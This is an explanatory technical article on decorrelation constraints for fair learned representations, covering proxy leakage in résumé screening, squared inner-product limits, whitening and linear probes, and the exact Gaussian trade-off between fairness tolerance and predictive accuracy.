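# Decorrelation constraints for fairness in learned representations: bounding the squared inner product with a sensitive direction

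## Learned representations, protected attributes and the aim of decorrelation

A decorrelation constraint limits how strongly a model's scores or internal data may correlate with a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. Engineers use it on models that help decide, for example, whom to interview or lend to. Most such models turn each input x, such as a résumé or loan file, into a list of numbers called the representation z, then compute a prediction from z. If the representations of men and women differ on average along some direction d, the designer can require the model to make almost no use of d, usually by keeping a squared inner product, which measures overlap with d, below a small tolerance ε.

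Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, worked with 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. To compare applicants' skills, they used Word2Vec, which gives each word a vector so that words with similar uses lie close together. They kept only the words for skills, job titles and the like, and averaged their vectors for each résumé. This average is the résumé's representation, or embedding, a point in space that lies near the points for similar careers and has no coordinate labelled "sex".

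### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the column that records sex does not reliably stop a model from using sex. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this policy, known as fairness through unawareness, and gives the usual reason it falls short, which is that other features, such as where someone lives, stand in for the missing one. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), proxies like these can be single features, like the name on a résumé, or combinations, like a browsing history.

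Amazon built a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company noticed the bias in 2015 and made women-related terms neutral. It still dropped the tool by early 2017, because it could not be sure that the tool would not learn another way to discriminate.

Weak proxies for a protected attribute can together predict it accurately. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history has thousands. Suppose n independent, normally distributed features each differ in mean between two equally large groups by a tenth of a standard deviation. When the features are added up, the gap between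 the group means grows with n while the noise grows only with √n, so the totals lie 0.1√n standard deviations apart. The best guess of a person's group is right 52% of the time with one feature, 69% with 100 and 94% with 1,000.

Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much of this remains in real résumés. They paired each man's résumé with a woman's of similar experience, degree, field and skills, so that a classifier could not simply learn that men and women hold different jobs. They then trained classifiers to predict the applicant's gender and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random woman gets a higher "female" score than a random man (0.5 is no better than random guessing, 1 is perfect). A simple model based on word counts reached 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links lowered this to 0.78, and also removing words like "waitress" and "salesman" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies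 as well did not change the score. BigBird, a language model for long documents, reached 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. The words it relied on most included "ballet", "wellesley" and "forklift".

Deleting more of the words that revealed gender lowered the gender classifier's score further, to 0.72 after 10,000 words and 0.54 after 40,000. But below about 0.7, the model that predicted which applicants got a callback also began to perform worse. The low scores probably overstate how well the method works, because the gender classifier was never retrained on the text with those words removed.

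Current language models pick up proxies for protected attributes without being trained to. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymized résumés, listing membership in the alumni tech network of either a historically Black college (Howard, Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown, Emory). That line was enough to bias the models' interview decisions. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college signals other things besides race. Their best evidence that race contributed to the bias is that the bias shrank when they neutralized a "race direction" inside the model, which they had computed from an unrelated dataset. This also shows that one can find the direction d and act on it.

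### Direction, projection and correlation in four résumés

Take four invented applicants whose representations have only two coordinates, with s = 1 for women and s = 0 for men.

| Applicant | s | z | Component along d | Score with weights (0.8, −0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Bea | 1 | (1, 3) | 3 | −1 |
| Carl | 0 | (−1, −3) | −3 | 1 |
| Dan | 0 | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

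The women's average is (1.5, 2) and the men's is (−1.5, −2). The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the sensitive direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

The **inner product** of two vectors, written ⟨ , ⟩, is found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. For Ana, ⟨z, d⟩ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because d has length 1, this is also how far Ana's point lies along d. Her **projection** onto d is the vector 2d = (1.2, 1.6), the part of z that lies along the sensitive direction. Subtracting this from z leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d.

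**Covariance** measures whether two quantities move together. It is the average, over people, of the product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. For the component along d and the attribute s, it is 1.25. Covariance depends on the units of measurement. Dividing it by both standard deviations (2.55 and 0.5) removes that dependence and gives the **correlation**, which is 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. The square of the correlation, **R²**, is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other explains, here 0.96.

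Now let a screening model score applicants by ⟨w, z⟩ for some list of weights w. The covariance of that score with sex depends on w only through its inner product with the sensitive direction:

cov(⟨w, z⟩, s) = ⟨w, cov(z, s)⟩ = 1.25 ⟨w, d⟩

Here cov(z, s) is the cross-covariance, the list of covariances between each coordinate of z and s. In the example it is (0.75, 1), which is 1.25 times d. A model that uses only the first coordinate has w = (1, 0), so ⟨w, d⟩ is 0.6 and the covariance of its output with s is 0.75. With w = (0.8, −0.6), the inner product is zero, and women and men both average 0, as the last column of the table shows. A limit on an inner product can therefore serve as a fairness condition.

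Squaring the inner product makes the limit apply to bias in either direction, and both directions occur in practice. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen language models on 24,024 paired job postings each, found one model that favoured White-coded names and others that favoured Black-coded names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

### Which kind of fairness decorrelation aims at

Two definitions of group fairness matter here. The model's yes-or-no decision is ŷ, and the true label, such as whether the applicant would do the job well, is y.

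**Demographic parity** (also called independence) requires the decision ŷ to be statistically independent of the attribute s: Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 1). In hiring, for example, the same share of women and men would get an interview. **Equalized odds** (also called separation), which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires this equality among people with the same label y: Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 0, y) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 1, y), for y = 0 and for y = 1. Women and men would then have the same chance of an interview among good candidates, and also among poor candidates.

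*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes both definitions as equalities between averages, and in that form the link to covariance is easy to see. If p is the share of people with s = 1, then

cov(ŷ, s) = p(1 − p) [Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)]

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, zero covariance between the decision and group membership is equivalent to demographic parity, and zero covariance within each true-label class is equivalent to equalized odds. A designer who decorrelates over the whole population is therefore aiming at demographic parity, even if unintentionally. For a graded score, zero covariance makes the group averages equal, but independence requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. A cutoff can therefore still pass the two groups at different rates when the covariance is zero.

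Parity has well-known problems. Hardt and colleagues point out that a firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. Parity also rules out the perfect predictor whenever y correlates with s. If 90% of one group repay their loans and 80% of another, a lender who foresaw every default would approve 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, which violates parity but satisfies equalized odds.

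A decent reply is that y may itself be biased. Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021) note in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* that historical data often contain bias, so a criterion that the perfect predictor satisfies carries the bias forward. In the résumé data, the label records whether the applicant got a callback, which is a recruiter's judgment, so equalized odds would treat recruiters' habits as the truth. The case for equalized odds looks better when the label is more objective, such as whether a loan was repaid. Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* that the two criteria cannot both hold except in trivial cases, so designers generally have to choose between them.

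Exact independence is also unattainable from a finite sample. Shah and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a quantity to keep below ε, and vary ε to trade fairness against accuracy. American employment practice also allows some tolerance through the "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a firm interviews half of the men who apply, it must interview at least 40% of the women. Demographic parity is stricter and requires the rates to be equal.

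### Why constrain the representation

The reason to apply all this to z, rather than to one model's final score, is that many models may use the same z. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes an impartial party that builds the representation and a vendor who may use only that representation. The vendor can then pursue its own objective without anyone having to audit each product. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) likewise considers third parties whose objectives nobody knows in advance. Sharing representations in this way has since become ordinary. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes medical centres that share image embeddings, rather than the images, for others to train small models on.

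The impartial party would like to promise full independence. If z is independent of s, then so is anything computed from z alone, and every later predictor satisfies demographic parity, as *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) explains. Decorrelation is a weaker guarantee that is much easier to achieve. *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (2025) defines it as the condition that the score ⟨w, z⟩ + b has zero correlation with s for every weight vector w and constant b. In the four-résumé example, subtracting each applicant's projection onto d achieves this. Ana and Carl both end up at (0.8, −0.6) and Bea and Dan at (−0.8, 0.6), so no method could then tell the women from the men. In real data, groups with equal averages can still differ in many other ways.

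The standard way to check whether a representation z reveals a sensitive attribute s is to train a **probe**, a small model that predicts s from z. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) does this for audio, assuming an adversary who has the embedding but not the recording and trains a lightweight classifier to recover the speaker's gender or identity. If the probe does no better than guessing, the designer has some evidence that the representation hides the attribute.

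The amount of evidence an audit finds for a protected attribute depends on the probe. In the résumé experiments, after names, gendered words and hobbies were removed, a logistic regression on off-the-shelf word vectors reached an AUROC of 0.68, while the word-count model reached 0.75 and BigBird 0.82 on the same résumés. An auditor who tried only the word vectors would have underestimated how much information about the attribute remained. In their review *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers usually train a few classifiers on z, but the number varies between papers and the settings are not always reported, which makes the results hard to compare.

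The idea of building such limits into model fitting took shape around 2013. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) published what they describe as the first study of linear regression under constraints on the effect of an attribute such as gender. They minimized squared error while controlling the groups' mean outcomes or the model's residuals. Zemel and colleagues applied the condition to the representation itself. Their model gives each person a probability of being assigned to each of a set of prototypes, and training pushes the average probability for each prototype toward equality between the two groups. From 2015, other researchers applied covariance limits to classifiers.

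Anyone who imposes a decorrelation constraint needs to find out how much it reduces accuracy and how much of s can still be recovered from z. If the quality that makes a good employee lies along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to d, the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy. If it lies along d, a strict constraint removes what the model was supposed to predict. Most real tasks are somewhere in between. How much of s can be recovered depends on whether one uses a linear probe or a more flexible one, and on whether one already knows y.

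## Writing the constraint as a quadratic inequality

In its simplest form, a decorrelation constraint is

(aᵀb)² ≤ ε

where aᵀb is another way to write the inner product ⟨a, b⟩. The designer chooses a, for example as the weights of a score. The vector b carries the sensitive attribute and stays fixed. In the four-résumé example, b is the cross-covariance (0.75, 1), which points along the sensitive direction d and has length 1.25. A score that uses only the first coordinate has a = (1, 0), so the left side is 0.75² = 0.5625, and the score violates any tolerance below that.

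Optimization software usually takes the constraint in matrix form. Because aᵀb and bᵀa are the same number,

(aᵀb)² = (aᵀb)(bᵀa) = aᵀ(bbᵀ)a ≤ ε

The entry of bbᵀ in row i and column j is bᵢbⱼ. For the résumés, the rows are (0.5625, 0.75) and (0.75, 1). Every column is a multiple of b, so the matrix has rank one, and only the part of a along d affects the result.

Taking square roots gives a third version:

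−√ε ≤ aᵀb ≤ √ε

These are two linear inequalities. The allowed vectors fill a slab between two planes perpendicular to b, each at a distance √ε/‖b‖ from the origin, where ‖b‖ is the length of b. With ε = 0.01, the slab for the résumés extends 0.1/1.25 = 0.08 to either side of the origin. With ε = 0, it shrinks to the single plane of vectors perpendicular to b.

A slab is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed vectors stays inside it. If a₁ᵀb and a₂ᵀb both lie between −√ε and √ε, so does the inner product of b with any weighted average of a₁ and a₂. When a convex loss is minimized over a convex set, every local minimum is also a global minimum. With a quadratic objective, the problem is a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP).

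The constraint is convex in a, but if a neural network produces a, the set of network weights that satisfy the constraint is usually not convex. Convexity also fails in general when the constraint limits a ratio, as in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), which caps the share of explained variance that comes from the attribute.

### Several coordinates and several attributes

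A representation z with k coordinates has a cross-covariance c = cov(z, s) with k entries, and the natural constraint is on its squared length, ‖c‖² = c₁² + … + c_k² ≤ ε. This single limit controls every linear score that anyone might later compute from z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

cov(⟨w, z⟩, s)² = (wᵀc)² ≤ ‖w‖² ‖c‖²

with equality when w points along c. So ε is the worst case over all weight vectors of length 1. Limiting each coordinate to ε separately is much weaker. The image embeddings that He and colleagues study have 768 coordinates, and a score that combined 768 small covariances could reach a squared covariance of 768ε.

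With several attributes, such as sex, race and age, there is one vector bⱼ for each. The designer can put one limit on the sum,

Σⱼ (aᵀbⱼ)² = aᵀ(b₁b₁ᵀ + … + b_m b_mᵀ)a ≤ ε

or a separate limit (aᵀbⱼ)² ≤ εⱼ on each. Both sets are convex. For two attributes in the plane, the summed limit normally gives an ellipse and the separate limits give a parallelogram.

Suppose the inner products are correlations with ten attributes and ε is 0.01. Under the summed limit, one attribute can have a correlation of 0.1 with the score if the other nine have none. If all ten correlations are equal, each can be at most about 0.032. Separate limits of 0.01 on each squared correlation would let all ten reach 0.1 at once. The summed limit also counts overlapping attributes twice. If two of the vectors are nearly the same, as they might be for "over 65" and "retired", the summed limit roughly halves the squared correlation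 allowed with what they share, while separate limits are unaffected.

Separate limits seem the better default when the law protects each attribute separately, because a summed limit allows a designer to offset more dependence on race with less on sex. A sum is convenient as a training loss, since it needs only one weight. *RedditBias* (2021), a study of bias in conversational language models, uses a sum. Its method takes pairs of opposed terms, halves the difference between their vectors, finds the most prominent directions among these differences, and sums a penalty on the inner products with those directions. The directions all describe the same bias, so there is little reason to limit each one separately. Shah and colleagues use separate limits even for a single attribute when they are unsure of b, since each limit covers a different possible position of b.

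### Projection, covariance and correlation

A bound on a squared inner product may constrain each example's projection on d, the average covariance with s, or the correlation with s. These constraints have different effects.

In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) constrained the projections of word vectors onto a gender direction d, which they computed as the average difference between the vectors of paired male and female words. Their loss sums (dᵀz)² over 1,031 gender-neutral words and 166 stereotyped professions, where z is a word's vector. This sum excludes words that ought to carry gender. Because d depends on the embedding being trained, they held it fixed during each pass through the data and recomputed it between passes.

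In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) applied a similar loss to the internal states of language models such as BERT. This time they summed squared inner products with the vectors for many gendered words, such as "she" and "man", without first taking differences. This is stricter than necessary, because a state orthogonal to both "he" and "she" also loses whatever the two words have in common.

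A covariance constraint doesn't limit any individual's projection. If two women have components 3 and −3 along d and two men have 2 and −2, the covariance with sex is zero because both groups average zero. Yet the mean squared projection is 6.5, the same as for Ana, Bea, Carl and Dan. A limit on projections would reduce this variation too, even though the two groups have the same average. But such a limit doesn't need a label s for each example, so it suits words, which have no sex.

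As with yes-or-no decisions, the covariance of z with a yes-or-no attribute is p(1 − p) times the gap between the group means, where p is the share of people with s = 1. As He and colleagues note, zero covariance is therefore equivalent to equal group means and to **linear guardedness**, which means that no linear predictor can guess s from z better than a constant guess can. When ε is above zero, group size matters. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for two equal groups and 0.0475 when one group is 5% of the population, so the same covariance tolerance allows a gap between means 5.3 times as large in the second case. With a correlation tolerance, the gap allowed is 2.3 times as large if the variance of z is the same.

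### Scale, whitening and the linear probe

The units of z cause a worse problem for a covariance limit. Suppose half the applicants are women and z = 0.01·s, so that z is 0.01 for every woman and 0 for every man. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and its square is 0.00000625. This easily meets a tolerance of 0.0001, even though multiplying z by 100 recovers s exactly.

Training can satisfy the covariance limit through this loophole without anyone intending it. If gradient steps shrink z and enlarge the next layer's weights to match, the covariance falls but the predictions stay the same. A limit on projections has the same weakness. Limiting correlation avoids it, because the correlation between 0.01·s and s is still 1.

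For a representation with many coordinates, the remedy is **whitening**. If z has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the whitened version is

z̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ)

The coordinates of the whitened representation are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. If some of the original coordinates are redundant, Σ has no inverse, so they must be dropped first. In the example, whitening subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both 0.005, which gives 1 for women and −1 for men. The covariance with s is now 0.5.

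After whitening, the squared length of the cross-covariance shows how well a linear probe can do. Let c = cov(z̃, s), and let the probe predict s as α + uᵀz̃. The best α is the mean of s, and the probe's mean squared error is then

Var(s) − 2uᵀc + ‖u‖² = Var(s) − ‖c‖² + ‖u − c‖²

The term ‖u‖² is the variance of uᵀz̃, and it takes this simple form only because z̃ is white. The probe's weights u appear on the right only in the last term, which is zero when u = c. The smallest possible error is Var(s) − ‖c‖², so the best probe explains this share of the variance in s:

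R² = ‖c‖² / Var(s)

For z = 0.01·s this is 0.5²/0.25 = 1, as it should be. *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for several attributes, in which the error is the number of whitened attributes minus the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix. The derivation uses only means and covariances, so the data need not be Gaussian.

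In the four-résumé example, measuring only the correlation along d slightly underestimates the leakage. The component along d had an R² of 0.96, while the whitened calculation gives exactly 1. The best probe is 0.5 + 0.2z₁ + 0.1z₂, which equals 1 for both women and 0 for both men. Its direction is (2, 1), although the group means differ along (3, 4), because the probe accounts for the correlation between the two coordinates. The underestimate can be large in real embeddings, where coordinates can be much more strongly correlated, so one should whiten rather than rely on d alone.

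With whitening and the division by Var(s), the tolerance ε is the largest share of the variance in s that any linear probe can explain. The table shows what this means for guessing a yes-or-no attribute, assuming two equally large groups whose scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Tolerance ε | Largest correlation of a linear score with s | How often the best guess from that score is right |
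| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 72% |

Small tolerances are hard to verify when there are many coordinates. Even if s is purely random, a linear fit with k coordinates and n people has an average R² of k/(n − 1) on the data used to fit it. For 768 coordinates and 10,000 people that is 0.077, so a designer who wants to confirm ε = 0.01 needs either many more people or fresh data to test on. However, He et al. show that removing linear dependence exactly on one sample can still leave some in new data. When the original signal was strong, the remaining squared gap between the whitened group means scales with the number of coordinates divided by the fitting sample size.

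### Where the square comes from

The square is convenient because it treats positive and negative bias alike, and it also follows from the stronger goal of independence. The representation z is independent of s when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), is a standard measure of how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q. When P is the joint distribution and Q is the product, the divergence is the **mutual information** I(z; s), the amount of information that z carries about s.

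Ideally, one would maximize I(z; y), the information about the task, while keeping I(z; s) below a tolerance. Two closely related problems are the information bottleneck, which compresses data while keeping information about a target, and the privacy funnel, which keeps a set amount of information about the data while leaking as little as possible about something private. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) shows that no efficient method solves either problem exactly in every case, unless P = NP. This makes approximations attractive for problems of this kind.

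When the dependence is weak, P is close to Q, and one can write P = Q + δ. Expanding the logarithm gives

D(P‖Q) = Σ δ + ½ Σ δ²/Q + smaller terms

The first sum is zero because P and Q both add up to 1. The remaining term is quadratic in δ, and Σ δ²/Q is called the χ² divergence. When dependence is weak, its measure is therefore quadratic in δ to a first approximation, for any distribution.

Shah and colleagues apply this idea to Gaussian data. In their Theorem 1, the input x, the target y and the attribute s are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the representation z is a single number computed from x, possibly with added noise. They minimize the squared error of predicting y from z, subject to a limit on a second-order version of the KL divergence, which they take from *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*. For Gaussians with mean zero and covariance matrices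 Σ_P and Σ_Q, it is

D̄(P‖Q) = ½ ‖Σ_Q^(−1/2)(Σ_P − Σ_Q)Σ_Q^(−1/2)‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Here P is the joint distribution of z and s, and Q is the product. The two covariance matrices have the same diagonal, so their difference contains only cov(z, s), twice. The multiplications on either side divide it by both standard deviations and turn it into the correlation ρ. The squares add up to 2ρ², and half of that is ρ². The fairness limit is thus ρ(z, s)² ≤ ε, and shrinking z doesn't help to meet it.

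The objective simplifies in the same way. The error of the best prediction of y from z is Var(y)(1 − ρ(z, y)²), so minimizing the error means maximizing ρ(z, y)².

It remains to turn correlations into inner products. Whiten x, scale y, s and z to variance 1, and let b_y, b_s and a be their cross-covariances with the whitened input x̃. Shah and colleagues call these canonical correlation matrices, though here each is just a vector. Since z is computed from x alone, it equals aᵀx̃ plus noise that has nothing to do with s or y. It follows that ρ(z, s) = aᵀb_s and ρ(z, y) = aᵀb_y. The part aᵀx̃ has variance ‖a‖², which cannot exceed the total variance of 1. The problem becomes

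maximize (aᵀb_y)² subject to (aᵀb_s)² ≤ ε and ‖a‖ ≤ 1

This is a QCQP with an explicit solution. The published proof uses a semidefinite program from earlier work by Bu, Wang and Wornell, which replaces aaᵀ with a matrix A. The fairness constraint then becomes tr(b_s b_sᵀA) ≤ ε, which has the same rank-one form. By the probe formula, ‖b_s‖² is the R² of the best linear probe for s on the raw input. If this is below ε, the slab contains every vector of length 1 or less, and the constraint has no effect.

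For jointly Gaussian z and s one can also compute the mutual information exactly. With both variables scaled to variance 1, the KL formula for Gaussians reduces to the determinant of the matrix with rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1), which is 1 − ρ². Hence

I(z; s) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) ≤ −½ ln(1 − ε) whenever ρ² ≤ ε

For small ε the bound is about ε/2 nats. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits, and at ε = 0.5 it is half a bit. For comparison, the answer to a fair yes-or-no question carries 1 bit. Further computation on z alone cannot add information about the sensitive attribute, so for Gaussian data a limit on correlation also limits what nonlinear predictors can recover. However, a yes-or-no attribute is never jointly Gaussian with anything, and for non-Gaussian data the bound can fail completely.

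Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, avoid the Gaussian assumption by working with variables that take finitely many values. Their designer sees x but not s, and chooses a random mapping from x to z that maximizes I(z; y). There is a limit on I(z; x), to force compression, and a χ² limit that must hold for every value of z:

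Σ_s (P(s | z) − P(s))² / P(s) ≤ ε

The paper's opening definition has P(s)² in the denominator, but its derivation uses the standard form given here. The paper also mostly writes the tolerance as ε². If half the applicants are women and ε = 0.01, the probability that an applicant is a woman, given any single representation, must be between 45% and 55%. For a yes-or-no attribute, the average of the left side over z is the R² of the best possible predictor of s, linear or not. This constraint is therefore stricter than a limit on a linear probe's R².

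To reach a quadratic problem, Zamani and colleagues write P(s | z) as P(s) plus a shift of size √ε and apply the same expansion of the KL divergence. This gives

I(z; y) ≈ ½ ε Σ_z P(z) ‖W L_z‖²

where L_z is the rescaled shift and W is a matrix built from the known distributions. The fairness limit becomes ‖L_z‖² ≤ 1. That is a ball rather than a slab, because L_z describes the shift in s itself, not a vector of weights that may or may not overlap with s. When s has two values, the best L_z is a singular vector of W. The derivation requires x to have exactly as many values as s, which rules out anything like a résumé unless someone first reduces it to a handful of categories.

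The approximation is also accurate only for very small ε. In the paper's numerical example, where x, y and s each take two values, the approximate answer stays close to the result of an exhaustive search at the smallest tolerances. At the largest tolerance, ε = 0.0025 in the notation used here, the formula gives I(z; x) as 0.70 nats, which is impossible because I(z; x) cannot exceed the entropy of x, 0.56 nats. The theorem's condition covers this example only up to a tolerance of about 0.00016.

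## The exact solution for Gaussian data and its cost in accuracy

The Gaussian problem of Shah and colleagues has an exact solution at every tolerance ε, so one can work out what each level of fairness costs in accuracy. The problem is

maximize (aᵀb_y)² subject to (aᵀb_s)² ≤ ε and ‖a‖ ≤ 1

As before, the objective is the R² with which the score z predicts the target y, and the fairness constraint limits the R² with which z predicts the attribute s. Without that constraint, the best a is the unit vector along b_y, which gives an R² of ‖b_y‖².

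Maximizing (aᵀb_y)² is not a convex problem. But a and −a give the same objective value and satisfy the same constraints, so it is enough to maximize aᵀb_y, which is linear in a.

### Why a plane is enough

With 500 inputs, a has 500 entries, but Proposition 1 of Shah and colleagues reduces the search to two dimensions. Any allowed a is the sum of a part in the plane containing b_y and b_s and a remainder perpendicular to that plane. The remainder has zero inner product with both vectors, so dropping it changes neither correlation and cannot increase ‖a‖, which stays at most 1. The plane therefore contains an equally good vector for every allowed a.

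The 2023 paper states that "the" optimal solution lies in the plane. The conference version, *Group Fairness with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Shah, Shen and colleagues, 2024), correctly changes this to "an" optimal solution. If b_y and b_s are parallel and the constraint binds (it rules out the unconstrained solution), the best a has length less than 1, and adding a perpendicular remainder affects neither the objective nor the constraint, so the optimal solution is not unique.

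The same argument works for several attributes. With three, the search takes place in the space spanned by b_y and the three attribute vectors, which has at most four dimensions.

### Where the solution lies

Draw the plane with b_s pointing to the right. The vectors of length at most 1 fill a disc. The fairness constraint keeps the horizontal coordinate of a between −c and c, where

c = √ε/‖b_s‖

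If c is below 1, the constraint cuts off the left and right ends of the disc. The solution is the remaining point farthest in the direction of b_y. Let θ be the acute angle between b_y and b_s (if the angle is obtuse, we replace b_s with −b_s, which doesn't affect the constraint). The cosine of θ is the correlation between the best prediction of y from the inputs and the best prediction of s.

If cos θ ≤ c, the unit vector along b_y is in the allowed region, so the constraint does not reduce accuracy. This happens whenever ε is at least ‖b_s‖² cos²θ, the squared correlation between the unconstrained score and s.

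If cos θ > c, that unit vector lies in one of the removed ends, and the solution moves to the edge of the slab. On the edge the horizontal coordinate is fixed at c, and moving up brings a farther in the direction of b_y until it reaches the circle. The solution is the corner where the edge and the circle meet:

a = (c, √(1 − c²))

Lemma 1 of Shah and colleagues has three cases, because b_y can lie on either side of b_s. The two cases in which the constraint binds are mirror images.

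In these coordinates b_y is ‖b_y‖(cos θ, sin θ). Taking the inner product with a, squaring it and dividing by ‖b_y‖² gives the share of the original R² that the constrained score retains:

retained share = (c·cos θ + √(1 − c²)·sin θ)²

The fraction of R² kept is also the squared cosine of the angle between the constrained score and b_y. Under exact decorrelation (ε = 0), this fraction is sin²θ, which is 97% at θ = 80°, 75% at 60°, 50% at 45° and 25% at 30°.

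To use the solution, a designer whitens the inputs, computes b_y and b_s, builds the vector a from c and the two perpendicular directions, and multiplies a by Σ^(−1/2) to get weights for the original inputs. The vector a has length 1 at the corner, so the score needs no added noise.

At zero tolerance, the score is b_y minus its projection onto b_s. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* gives the same solution for several directions at once, subtracting from each target direction its projection onto the span of the sensitive directions. Its inputs are Gaussian and already white, but y and s can be any functions of their directions plus independent noise, so s can be binary. Uncorrelated components of a Gaussian vector are independent, so the representation is independent of s in that model.

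### A worked trade-off curve

Suppose ‖b_y‖ = 0.8, ‖b_s‖ = 0.5 and θ = 45°. The unconstrained score has an R² of 0.8² = 0.64, and its squared correlation with s is 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125. Any tolerance of 0.125 or more therefore leaves R² at 0.64.

At ε = 0.01, c is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The retained share is (0.2 × 0.707 + 0.980 × 0.707)² = 0.696, which leaves an R² of 0.445. The last column of the table gives the typical prediction error, √(1 − R²), in standard deviations of y.

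| Tolerance ε | Retained share of R² | R² for the target | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 or more | 100% | 0.640 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.634 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.576 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 70% | 0.445 | 0.74 |
| 0.001 | 56% | 0.360 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.320 | 0.82 |

Cruder methods do much worse than the exact solution, which reaches an R² of 0.445 for y at a leakage of 0.01. A designer could add noise to the unconstrained score until its squared correlation with s fell from 0.125 to 0.01, but this would shrink the R² by the same factor, to 0.051. A designer could also use the unconstrained score for a random 8% of people and the fully decorrelated score for everyone else. The average leakage would again be 0.01, and the R² would be 0.346.

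*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) shows that for Gaussian data no representation beats the corner solution, even when z can have many coordinates, be nonlinear in the inputs and include randomness. Leakage is measured there as the variance in s that the best predictor, linear or not, can explain from z. Theorem 5.3 of the paper gives an upper limit on the explained variance in y, and this limit is the retained-share formula above in different notation.

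The proof optimizes over a matrix rather than a single vector a. In *SDP Methods for Sensitivity-Constrained Privacy Funnel and Information Bottleneck Problems*, Bu, Wang and Wornell do the same in the semidefinite program that Shah and colleagues used. Optimizing over a matrix allows representations with several coordinates, but it does not improve the best result when there is one target and one attribute.

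For data that are not Gaussian, Zhao and colleagues' formula still gives an upper limit on accuracy, provided the best predictions of y and s are linear in some set of features, possibly infinite. Limiting all leakage then reduces accuracy by at least the amount the formula gives, and possibly more.

Zhao and colleagues also compared four trained representations with this limit, using records of 1,823 law students, with undergraduate grade average as the target and gender as the attribute. Their figures give a cos²θ of about 0.028 (θ near 80°), so exact removal should lose only about 3% of the explained variance. At zero leakage, the limit on explained variance in grades was 0.040. The four methods reached between 0.013 and 0.022 while leaking 3% to 5% of the variance in gender, and the paper concludes that all four are far from the limit. I don't think the methods account for the whole gap,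 because this version of the limit assumes that the inputs determine a student's grades exactly.

 

### Why the last steps toward zero cost most

In the worked example, tightening ε from 0.125 to 0.05 lowers R² by 0.064. Tightening it from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers R² by another 0.131, and going from 0.01 to 0 lowers it by another 0.125. The loss per 0.01 reduction in ε rises from about 0.009 in the first step to about 0.033 in the second and 0.125 in the third.

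The reason is that ε limits a squared correlation, while the score gains accuracy in proportion to the correlation itself. For small ε, the formula is approximately

retained share ≈ sin²θ + sin(2θ)·√ε/‖b_s‖

The slope of √ε grows without bound as ε approaches zero, so accuracy rises fastest when the tolerance is just above zero. In the example, the retained share is roughly 0.5 + 2√ε, so a tolerance of 0.0001 raises it from 50% to 52%. The exception is θ = 0, where sin(2θ) is zero and the retained share is ε/‖b_s‖², which is linear in ε.

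At the other end of the curve, the first reductions in correlation lower accuracy only slightly. Turning the score away from b_y by a small angle loses a fraction of the R² roughly equal to the square of that angle in radians. In the example, halving the squared correlation from 0.125 to 0.0625 turns the score by 15° and loses 6.7% of the R², whereas removing the correlation entirely loses 50%.

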